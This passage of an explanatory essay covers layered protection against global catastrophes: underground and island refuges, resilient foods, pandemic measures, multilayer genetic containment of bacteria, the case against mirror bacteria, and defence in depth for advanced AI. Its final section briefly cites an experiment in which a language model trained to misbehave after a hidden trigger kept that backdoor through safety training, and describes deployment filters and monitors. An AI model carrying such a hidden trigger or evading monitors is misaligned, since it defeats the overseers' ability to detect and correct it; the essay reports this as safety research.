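Dairy cattle show the risk of a uniform population. Holsteins dominate herds in many regions because they produce so much milk, usually on a grain-rich diet. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, consider it uncertain whether Holsteins could live for long on straw and similar leftovers if people needed the grain themselves. Jerseys and Guernseys might cope better, but they are less common, and replacing the herds would take too long in a global famine.

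### A refuge for 150 people

Cold War governments built shelters to save as many citizens as possible or to keep officials alive. Jebari's refuge is meant to keep alive a group able to repopulate the Earth. It would be underground, far from cities and military bases, in a disused mine, a cave or an old bunker. The region should have few earthquakes and a protected source of groundwater. It should also have good soil and a mild climate for the people who come out, although such places are seldom far from other people.

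About 150 people aged 18 to 40 would live in the refuge at a time. That is the usual figure for "Dunbar's number", anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Most would be ordinary citizens drafted at random, as for jury duty, and screened for serious medical or psychological problems. A small staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners would join them. Frozen embryos would add genetic variety.

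The refuge would have to support its residents for at least a few decades. They would grow vegetables without soil under artificial light, keep fish in tanks and draw power from a small nuclear reactor. One reactor that Jebari mentions runs for 30 years without new fuel. The residents would also have solar panels, tools and manuals for rebuilding an industrial society, because earlier generations have used up most of the easily reached coal and oil.

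Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, point out that an underground refuge can overheat. They suggest carrying the heat away through pipes, or building beside running groundwater or in ice. Making food chemically would use less energy than growing it, though people might not enjoy eating it.

The people in a refuge may be harder to manage than the heat. In the Biosphere 2 experiment, a crew lived in a sealed dome. Food and oxygen ran short, and the crew became depressed and split into factions. Jebari wants refuges to have plenty of room, indoor gardens and useful work for everyone. The residents must be able to seal the door against intruders, but some may want to leave to look for their families. Jebari suggests requiring a simple majority to agree before anyone opens the door, or locking it for a time after a signal such as a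 crash in world share prices. Nobody knows which rule would work, and Jebari expects the first crews to provide the evidence.

The cost estimate is very rough. An American Ohio-class submarine, with a reactor and a crew of 155, costs about 2 billion dollars. Jebari allows for a refuge costing ten times as much and compares it with a colony on the Moon. One study put a lunar base for four people at 35 billion dollars, plus more than 7 billion a year. Scaled up to 80 people, which Jebari takes as the minimum for repopulating the Earth, the base would cost about 700 billion dollars, plus 150 billion a year. Even at 20 billion, the refuge would cost a thirty-fifth as much to build. However, unlike a submarine, it would have to feed its residents for decades, and Jebari gives no running cost. If the highest estimate of the minimum viable population is right, humanity would need about 270 such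 refuges, and their residents would have to meet.

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes using military submarines, or vessels derived from them, as refuges. They already have years of energy, oxygen and fresh water, and the paper suggests they might also be able to provide food.

### When the crew changes

Jebari wants people in the refuge all the time because some germs spread before anyone falls ill. If the refuge stood empty until the alarm, the people who ran to it might already carry the disease. Residents who had been inside since before the outbreak would be safe.

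Hardly anyone would agree to spend a lifetime underground, so Jebari would replace the residents every year or so, after at least a few weeks in quarantine. This reopens the route that permanent occupation is meant to close, since a germ that can spread unnoticed for months could also pass through a quarantine of a few weeks. Suppose it spreads for *s* months before anyone notices, quarantine lasts *q* months, and the crew changes every *r* months. If every new crew that enters quarantine during the outbreak is infected, then

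chance that the disease gets in = (s − q)/r

as long as *s* is greater than *q* but by no more than *r*. With three unnoticed months, one month of quarantine and a yearly change, the chance is one in six. That is far better than an empty shelter would do against the same germ. Three months of quarantine would bring the chance down to zero, but nobody can know in advance how long an unknown germ will stay hidden.

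Several refuges would help more, provided they did not all change crews at the same time. If twelve refuges changed crews in turn, one each month, the same germ would get into only two of them. If all twelve changed crews on the same day, or used the same quarantine centre, one mistake could infect them all.

Real quarantines also sometimes fail. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Australia and New Zealand made arriving travellers spend 14 days in special facilities. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, note multiple failures in both countries.

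### Who would survive without a refuge?

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) writes that humanity already has something like refuges. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carry more than 100 people and can stay under water for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and rarely meet anyone who might infect them. A new refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could.

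Beckstead went through the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found few that met the last two conditions.

| Hazard | Would a refuge add much? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI or aliens, or a physics accident that destroys the planet | No | The refuge would be destroyed too |
| Earthquakes and hurricanes | No | Nearly everyone survives anyway |
| Severe climate change or a nearby supernova | No | The damage lasts too long |
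| Engineered pandemic | Possibly | Remote peoples may survive, but may never rebuild an industrial society |
| Fallout from cobalt bombs | In theory | Such bombs probably could not cover the whole Earth |
| Several years of failed harvests | Possibly | Other people have food too, but may fight over it |
| Social collapse | Possibly | The refuge keeps skills, food and tools in one place |

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to leave long-lasting radioactive fallout. Jebari says this fallout could remain deadly for about 60 years, so people might have to stay underground for decades. The 30-year reactor would run out of fuel halfway through that period. Beckstead adds that nobody is publicly known to have built such a bomb.

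For the last two hazards in the table, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving people and supplies. Its advantage would be that its residents were isolated and already organised, but they might have prepared for the wrong kind of life. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, argues that 100 people cannot run an industrial society and would have to start by hunting and gathering. He would therefore fill a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools, whereas Jebari would provide solar panels and manuals.

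None of this directly answers Jebari's main argument, which is about catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. Beckstead replies that these will probably resemble the known ones, which are too destructive for a refuge to survive, too mild for it to matter, or dangerous mainly through hunger and social collapse. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the known catastrophes are only the ones people have imagined. Still, it shows that a refuge would matter only in a narrow range of cases. To leave its residents as the only survivors, a hazard would have to make the surface deadly everywhere, for longer than existing shelters and submarines could hold out but not longer than the refuge could.

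People who give little weight to future generations have little reason to pay for a refuge that fills so narrow a gap. Even if a catastrophe were certain and the refuge worked perfectly, saving 150 people for 2 to 20 billion dollars would cost 13 to 133 million dollars per person. Jebari's case rests instead on the trillions of people who might live if humanity lasts as long as a successful mammal species, about 10 million years.

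A refuge could also make leaders more reckless. During the Cold War, critics feared that shelters would tempt governments to fight a nuclear war instead of preventing one. Baum thinks this danger is limited for global catastrophes because they are so horrifying, but adds that nobody has studied it rigorously. Jebari's lottery would probably reduce this risk, since the leaders who decide on war would have no reserved places.

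### Islands that already have farms and hospitals

An island country can close its borders without building a refuge or finding a crew. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for the islands most likely to keep a technological civilisation going through a catastrophic pandemic. They combined 14 indicators into a score from 0 to 1. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58.

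Covid-19 provided a partial test of islands as refuges. Boyd and colleagues compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, in 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021. After adjustment for age, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, which explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere.

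This is encouraging, but five places are a small sample, and they had other things in common besides their strategy. The link between closed borders and fewer deaths weakened when the researchers controlled for government corruption. Covid-19 was also mild compared with the pandemics an island refuge is meant for, and the islands could still import fuel and medicine during it.

Islands would fare differently in other catastrophes. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on pandemics, infrastructure failures, and events that block sunlight, such as nuclear war and large volcanic eruptions, and found no place resilient against all of them. Australia came closest. It produces a lot of food and lies far from most likely nuclear targets, but its alliance with the United States might make it a target. New Zealand has active volcanoes and little industry,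 and Iceland is so far north that it would cool severely if sunlight were blocked. Remoteness helps a country keep disease out, but it also leaves the country far from help if its power grid fails.

Jehn and colleagues warn that their result partly reflects which countries researchers have studied. Much of the work on Australia and New Zealand comes from a small group of researchers, including Boyd, who co-wrote the review. Jehn and colleagues therefore do not offer a definitive ranking. Since different places are vulnerable to different hazards, preparing several seems wiser than relying on the one with the best score.

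Even the islands favoured as refuges have a lot to prepare. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that New Zealand's present output of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war. The country could grow more of them, or rely on animals that eat hardy grass. But when the government was about to publish its first National Security Strategy, researchers quoted by the University of Otago said they knew of no plan for such a catastrophe.

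Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, estimated how much land Palmerston North in New Zealand would need to feed itself. The city has about 92,000 people, close to the world median for a city. They used aerial images to measure the gardens, parks and sports fields where people could grow food, and found that these could feed a fifth of the population. Feeding the rest would take at least 1,140 hectares of farmland close to the city, plus about 110 hectares of rapeseed to make fuel for the machinery. In the most severe nuclear winter they considered, yields would fall by about 61 per cent, so the city would need much more land.

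### Food when the harvests fail

Refuges and islands could save a small part of humanity from famine, whereas reserve food might save most people. The world's food stocks would last about six months. A nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere could block sunlight for years and, in the worst year, cut production of the main crops by up to 90 per cent. Storing enough food to cover the gap would be extremely expensive and would leave less for people to eat now. In their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed preparing to produce food in other ways, including some that need no sunlight.

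García Martínez and colleagues say that "resilient foods" must be able to feed a large part of the world, remain productive when resources are scarce, and scale up before the stored food runs out.

The quickest step is to stop feeding crops to animals. Livestock eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9 per cent go into biofuels and other uses. In a normal year, growing crops only for people to eat would feed about 4 billion more. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the 150-million-tonne scenario in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*. Without adaptation, the world would have 15 per cent of the calories it needed. Using feed and biofuel crops as food, rationing, managing stocks well and wasting less would raise that to 51 per cent.

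New production would have to supply the other half. Farmers could move potatoes, wheat and other hardy crops towards the tropics, where many areas would probably stay free of frost. Simple greenhouses of plastic sheeting might provide about 30 per cent of the world's needs after the first year, and milk from cattle fed on grass and crop residues about 8.5 per cent. Adding these estimates together may overstate the total, since they come from separate studies and the food sources could need the same land, workers and materials.

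Factories can also make food without farms. García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger (2024) describe methods in *Food Without Agriculture* that include growing microbes on natural gas and making nutrients by purely chemical means. Together, the methods can provide all the main nutrients and vitamins. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that a mixture of resilient foods could provide an adequate diet even in the most extreme cases, although some vitamins or minerals might run low.

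These factories would be useless if the catastrophe destroyed the power grid. Fields would still get sunlight, but without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machines, yields of the main crops would fall by 35 to 48 per cent. *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass* describes a simpler method that uses enzymes to turn plant fibre into food. A full-scale nuclear war might take away both sunlight and industry, so a sensible reserve would include foods that depend on neither.

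Trade may matter more than any single food. Rivers and colleagues estimate that if countries stopped trading food completely in the severe nuclear winter, 32 to 85 per cent of people would face famine, even with various resilient foods. Trade would also be needed to move seed of hardy varieties and spare machinery, because the countries with the most of these would not be the ones that could still grow crops. Yet a country that is hungry or afraid of infection has strong reasons to close its borders.

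Most of this evidence comes from models. García Martínez and colleagues say that nobody has tested how fast people could build greenhouses on such a scale. They also call for trials of whether many farmers could switch quickly to crops they had never grown. Beckstead suspects that such tests would do more for humanity's recovery than building refuges.

Governments could create one reserve without storing any food. In 2022 American biofuel producers used maize with enough calories for about 600 million people, and the law requires a fixed volume of biofuel even when harvests are poor. García Martínez and colleagues suggest changing such rules so that biofuel producers stop buying maize when food prices become very high. Farmers would keep their market in normal years, and the maize could feed people in a catastrophe.

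## Layered protection against pandemics and engineered organisms

Reserve food is useful whatever has ruined the harvest. Britain's pandemic preparations were much narrower. It had planned for influenza, and then faced a coronavirus. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on the country's preparedness. Its chair, Heather Hallett, said Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ben Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). VaccineNation's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change* adds that people had assumed the country was among the best prepared in the world. According to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the inquiry thought better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage.

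Planning for influenza was reasonable because influenza has caused several pandemics and some of the same measures work against other diseases. But planners mistakenly treated this one scenario as if it covered the rest. Respirators filter out both influenza viruses and coronaviruses, but stockpiled influenza drugs don't work against coronaviruses.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett warned that there would be another pandemic. The inquiry recommended simpler emergency structures, a single independent body responsible for preparedness, and a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to REHIS, Scotland's institute for environmental health. Rasmussen's advice about testing standby barriers applies to these exercises. If a pandemic plan develops a serious hidden fault once every ten years on average, and officials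 hold an exercise every three years and repair whatever it reveals, the plan is faulty about 14 per cent of the time. But if officials rehearse influenza again, they won't find faults that appear only with other pathogens.

### Several leaky measures at once

A public health measure can be useful even if it stops only a minority of infections. To make an outbreak shrink, a country has to get the average number of people infected by each case, R, below one. If the effects of the measures multiply, then

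R = R₀ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

where R₀ is the number without any measures and each *a* is the share of infections that one measure prevents.

A modest extra layer can determine whether an epidemic grows or dies out. Suppose R₀ is 3 and each measure prevents 30 per cent of infections. Three measures bring R down to 1.03, so 1,000 new cases grow to about 1,330 after ten rounds of infection. A fourth brings R down to 0.72, and the 1,000 cases shrink to fewer than 40.

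The calculation holds only if each measure prevents the same share of the remaining infections regardless of which other measures are in place. Closing offices achieves little if people are already staying at home. If the fourth measure overlaps completely with the first three, R stays at 1.03 and the outbreak keeps growing. Some measures work much better together. Testing, for example, prevents few infections unless people who test positive isolate. Measures can also weaken each other. Yan and colleagues found that people in the United States spent less time at home after mask orders.

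It is often impossible to tell from case counts how much each measure contributed. If every country closed its schools and banned gatherings in the same week, the records would show only the combined effect, and any split between the two measures would fit the data equally well. People also become more careful on their own when hospitals fill up. So a government may have good evidence that a package of measures worked without knowing which parts it could drop next time.

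### Protection against an unidentified germ

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), argued in 2025 for defences that work even when the germ is unknown. The plan, described in *The four pillars*, combines protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, early detection and medical treatments. The equipment and clean air are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists identify the germ and develop a vaccine or drug.

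*The four pillars* compares equipment for protecting people from airborne germs. A protection factor of 100 roughly means that the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the germs they would without the equipment.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit, in dollars | Cost per person per day over six months, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | 0.50–1 | 0.25–0.50 |
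| Reusable rubber respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | 20–80 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | 10,000 | 600–2,500 | 5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | 1 million | 2,000–10,000 | 50–100 |

Snyder-Beattie prefers the reusable rubber ("elastomeric") respirator, which protects much better than a disposable one for about the same daily cost. Buying one for each of Britain's roughly 69 million people would cost between 1.4 and 5.5 billion dollars, before storage, distribution and help with fitting. A government could spend far less at first by starting with the workers who supply food, water, power and medical care.

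These factors apply only while people are wearing the equipment. Suppose a nurse has a respirator with a factor of 100 but takes it off to eat and drink for 5 per cent of the time spent near infected people. The nurse's exposure falls by a factor of only about 17, because most of the remaining exposure happens while the respirator is off. A respirator ten times better would raise this factor to about 20. Keeping the original respirator and using filters or ultraviolet lamps to remove nine-tenths of the germs from the air would raise it to about 170, because cleaner air also protects people when their respirators are off. Cleaning the air helps less when two people talk face to face, because they breathe each other's air before it can be cleaned.

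Broad surveillance is meant to provide an early warning. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in samples such as sewage and look for any sequence that is spreading, rather than testing for a list of known diseases. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has been infected, instead of one in 100, gains about 13 days. This helps only if somebody acts on the warning, and respirators have to be stockpiled beforehand to be useful in that time.

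Snyder-Beattie's team believes the whole plan could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half, according to the interviewer at 80,000 Hours. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes at 1 to 3 per cent. If both figures were right, the plan would prevent 40 to 120 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. But the estimate of a half is a judgement by people who fund this work, and nobody has tried the whole plan in a pandemic. Even if we know how well a respirator filters air, we don't know how many people would wear it properly for months, or whether frightened workers would still turn up for work. The plan concentrates on protecting people, so it would do little if a germ also attacked crops or wild plants.

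### Bacteria with several locks

Genetic engineers can also try to make a microbe unable to survive if it gets out. Some of these safeguards make the microbe depend on a chemical that people must supply, while others kill it when that chemical is missing. A mutation can disable either kind, so engineers measure how often cells escape. According to Moe-Behrens, Davis and Haynes (2013), in *Preparing synthetic biology for the world*, the US National Institutes of Health recommends a limit of less than one cell in 10⁸, or 100 million. A two-litre bottle of dense bacterial culture holds about 200 billion cells, so even this limit would allow nearly 2,000 survivors. (The paper gives half that number because it counts only 100 billion cells.)

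Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015), in *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*, built up such protection one layer at a time in *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They altered a gene the cell needs to survive so that it works only when certain synthetic chemicals are present. When they grew large numbers of cells and then removed the chemicals, about one cell in a million still formed a colony.

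If two such safeguards failed independently, only about one cell in a trillion should escape. But Gallagher and colleagues found no improvement when they put a second essential gene under the same kind of control. When they read the DNA of escaped cells, they kept finding mutations in the gene for a repressor, a protein that keeps other genes switched off. Both safeguards relied on that repressor, so one mutation could disable both, which is a common-cause failure.

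They fixed the problem by adding spare copies of the repressor gene and controlling different essential genes with different repressors. They also added an enzyme that cuts up the cell's DNA unless the right chemical is present. The last column of this table shows the product of the approximate rates they measured for the separate safeguards.

| Safeguards | Measured escape rate | Rate if failures were independent |
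|---|---|---|
| One controlled gene | about 1 in 1 million | – |
| Two controlled genes, same repressor | about 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| One controlled gene, spare repressors | 1 in 22 million | – |
| The same, plus a DNA-cutting enzyme | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 23 trillion |
| Two controlled genes, spare repressors and a DNA-cutting enzyme | less than 1 in 790 billion | about 1 in 9 billion billion |

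The strain with one controlled gene, spare repressors and the enzyme easily met the US guideline but escaped about 13,000 times as often as the product rule predicts. That ratio is very uncertain because the measured escape rate was close to the lowest the test could detect. With the strongest combination, Gallagher and colleagues started with 790 billion cells in a litre of liquid and found no survivors after two weeks. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about one in 260 billion.

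Nobody can check the last figure in the right-hand column, because it would take some 90 million litres of culture, or 36 Olympic swimming pools, to expect a single escape. Aircraft engineers face the same problem with failure rates of one in a billion hours. There is also reason to doubt the figure, because all three main safeguards in the strongest strain respond partly to the same chemical.

Layers also have drawbacks. Gallagher and colleagues note that earlier attempts to stack safeguards slowed the bacteria's growth, which gives an advantage to any mutant that loses its safeguards. Their own strains grew almost as fast as ordinary *E. coli*, and the escape rates they tracked stayed stable over 110 generations.

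### What a flask cannot show

A safeguard can fail outside the laboratory without any mutation. Gallagher and colleagues also made a strain that could not produce biotin, a vitamin it needs. Without added biotin, the strain died in a carefully controlled growth medium but survived in media made with blood or soil, which presumably already contained enough. Every cell could get past the barrier at once in such conditions, so they turned to synthetic chemicals that are unlikely to occur in nature.

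Safeguards can also fail over time. Gallagher and colleagues put about a billion cells of a strain with two separately controlled genes into a litre of liquid without the chemicals. The strain's measured escape rate was less than one in 2 billion, so there was probably no escaped mutant among them. But after 72 hours, an escaping population appeared. Gallagher and colleagues think that some cells had survived without multiplying, which gave them time to overcome the safeguards one after another. The escaped cells also had a mutation in a DNA repair gene. Such damage makes further mutations more common, so it can weaken all the remaining genetic barriers at once. When the strain also carried the DNA-cutting enzyme, the enzyme killed the lingering cells, and no escapees appeared in the four days of the test.

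Safeguards that contain engineered bacteria in the laboratory can be less effective inside a living animal. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* (2025) describes a safeguard meant to kill cells that escape another safeguard. Fewer than one cell in 10 billion escaped in the laboratory, but an estimated one in 10 million did after the bacteria had passed through the guts of mice. That rate is at least a thousand times higher than in the laboratory and ten times the US guideline. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, which discusses microbes for farmland, likewise warns that the best laboratory safeguards often let far more than one cell in 100 million escape under environmental conditions.

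The number of cells released matters as much as the escape rate. Gallagher and colleagues say that a live bacterial vaccine contains 1 to 10 million cells. If the upper limit on the escape rate of their strongest strain held inside the body, a dose of 10 million would have at most about a 1 in 77,000 chance of containing an escapee. The risk per patient is small, but a million such doses could still contain 13 escapees. The danger depends on what the escaped bacteria can do. A harmless gut bacterium would remain fairly harmless without its safeguards, so imperfect containment may be good enough for it.

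### The case against building mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would have no such harmless version. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, so it will exist only if somebody makes it.

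In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. They included Farren Isaacs, who had helped to build the layered *E. coli* strains, and Katarzyna Adamala, who had worked towards making mirror cells (Scientific American, *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Most of the scientists had been sceptical at first. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The paper could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

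They went through the barriers that might make such research safe and found each of them wanting.

Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on chemicals not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without them, or somebody might make a mistake. Using several safeguards would lower the chance of escape but not eliminate it, since even secure laboratories have accidents fairly regularly. If the bacteria did get out, mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy such measures across all the world's ecosystems.

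Even a perfect genetic safeguard would not address the larger risk that someone makes a mirror bacterium without it. Adamala and colleagues argue that this would be comparatively easy once a contained version existed, and that other laboratories could copy the method. Suppose the safeguards let only one cell in a trillion escape, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody, through carelessness or malice, produces an unprotected version. Adding a fifth genetic layer would then barely reduce the total risk.

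Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Engineers call this approach inherently safe design, like filling an airship with helium. It also sacrifices unusually little. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, and the paper does not propose new restrictions on that work. The case fits Gardiner's conditions for maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst outcome, well because there are no reliable probabilities, there is little to gain and the worst case is unacceptable. Hansson's questions about mere possibilities also apply well, because a mirror bacterium would be new, might spread without limit and would interfere with ecosystems that nobody could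 restore.

### Would they spread?

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily, and that drug-resistant germs are probably a greater threat. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production. Both findings can be true, since immune responses may occur in some experiments and not in others. Neither set of results comes from a whole mirror bacterium. If Perrin is right about antibiotics, doctors could save many patients, but this would not protect crops or wildlife.

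A separate objection, from ecologists, is that mirror organisms would compete poorly with existing ones. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled this competition in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) and concluded that mirror organisms were highly unlikely to become widespread. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them, and established species would take most of the rest. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* (2025) likewise argues that mirror microbes would be outcompeted and would at most live harmlessly in the body.

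Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* that whether mirror bacteria spread depends on how fast they die. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond reproduce once a day on average and die at the same rate, while mirror bacteria find less food and reproduce only 0.4 times a day. If mirror bacteria also die at the ordinary rate, they disappear. But if predators, viruses and rival microbes cause 70 per cent of ordinary deaths and cannot harm mirror bacteria, the mirror bacteria's death rate is only 0.3 per day and they slowly spread.

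In Pla-Mauri and colleagues' models, mirror bacteria can invade when predators attack only the natural bacteria. They consider this a special case that mostly requires a damaged ecosystem or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues reply that such killing is common in surface water, living soil and animal bodies. Five of the reply's six authors had signed the 2024 warning, so they are defending their own position, but they seem to be right that a model without this difference in death rates leaves out the main reason for concern. The models do show that spread is not inevitable, but nobody can release a mirror bacterium to find out how likely it is.

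The recommendation makes sense even if the critics are right. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that mirror bacteria could spread as feared, the benefits that Adamala and colleagues describe would still look very small compared with the possible loss. The critics would have to show that the chance is negligible or that mirror bacteria offer something valuable that chemistry cannot. A ban on experiments might have prolonged the false alarm over polywater, but here researchers can study how immune systems and antibiotics act on separate mirror molecules without building an organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for such work.

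### A hazard that stays absent only by agreement

An airship designer can permanently remove the hazard of hydrogen by using helium instead, but a scientist who decides not to make mirror bacteria does not prevent other laboratories from making them. This form of inherently safe design works only as long as everyone able to create the bacteria holds back, so it needs barriers of its own.

There is still time to build defences against mirror organisms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that scientists have made some mirror parts but no self-replicating mirror organism, and that AI models have little data on mirror systems to learn from, though they may speed up the research. BBC Science Focus cites expert estimates that a mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away. It reports no known group now trying to make one, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded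 projects, some as recently as 2019. According to *Microbial Primer*, the first mirror microbes would probably be fragile, but this would not contain them for long, because improving them would be much easier than creating them.

Adamala and colleagues proposed that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that governments prevent the production of complete sets of mirror genes or proteins, and that regulators consider monitoring purchases of certain materials. Anyone who tried to make a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult and expensive steps. These barriers could fail together, since a government that wanted mirror bacteria could pay for the work and waive its own rules.

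Scientists disagree about how early in the process of making mirror life a ban should begin. The dispute centres on the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in cells. Some researchers regard it as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell, while others would rather nobody made one. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a line drawn just before the final bad outcome leaves the world at risk if anyone crosses it even slightly. An earlier ban would give a wider safety margin but rule out more useful research. Zhu (2025), a specialist in mirror molecules, has called for a careful look at what making mirror life would take before anyone decides whether to impose moratoria and what they should cover.

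By late 2026 the proposals had support but little legal force. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international "red lines" and a dedicated global forum. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) went further, calling prevention "the only reliable defense". The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, was set up to turn the scientific warnings into recommendations for governments. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection might help contain a small release or reveal that somebody had broken a ban, but once the bacteria had spread through soil and water, it would mainly show where they had gone.

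## Layered safeguards for advanced AI

Scientists can still decide not to make mirror bacteria, but several companies already make and sell advanced AI, so they rely on safeguards instead. They call this approach defence in depth, a phrase they borrowed from nuclear engineers. Dung and Mai (2025) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that secure computer systems will only ever be one of several necessary layers, and that a model should behave well even when the other layers fail.

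Training layers are meant to change the model itself, for example so that it refuses harmful requests. Deployment layers surround a finished model. Filters check its inputs and outputs, monitors look for signs of trouble, and developers can cut it off from outside systems. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that developers were combining both kinds of layer with monitoring after release to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. The 2026 edition illustrates this with Reason's Swiss cheese model, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The 2026 edition also includes a layer to be provided by society, for which IISD, a research institute, lists stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions able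 to respond to new threats.

Open-weight models lack one of the three kinds of protection, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor their use. IISD reports that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace. Society then has to depend on the safeguards the developer built in during training and on its own resilience.

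The case for several layers is that no single safeguard is good enough alone. Dung and Mai quote the January 2025 edition of the international report, which concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even openly unsafe answers. But extra safeguards add nothing if the same thing can defeat all of them. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that gives some reason to fear this. The researchers had trained a model to behave badly only after a certain trigger, and three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove the behaviour.

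### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked which conditions could defeat seven techniques for aligning AI, or making it act as people intend. All seven work through a system's training or design. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, testing and regulation, although they think these could add a lot because they work so differently. In terms of the levels of defence used in nuclear safety, they compared several ways of doing one level's job and did not examine the levels behind it.

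Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

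The other four are further from normal practice. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker models, trains a model on the combined result, and repeats the process with the improved model. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

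Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

1. Cost: developers cannot or will not pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
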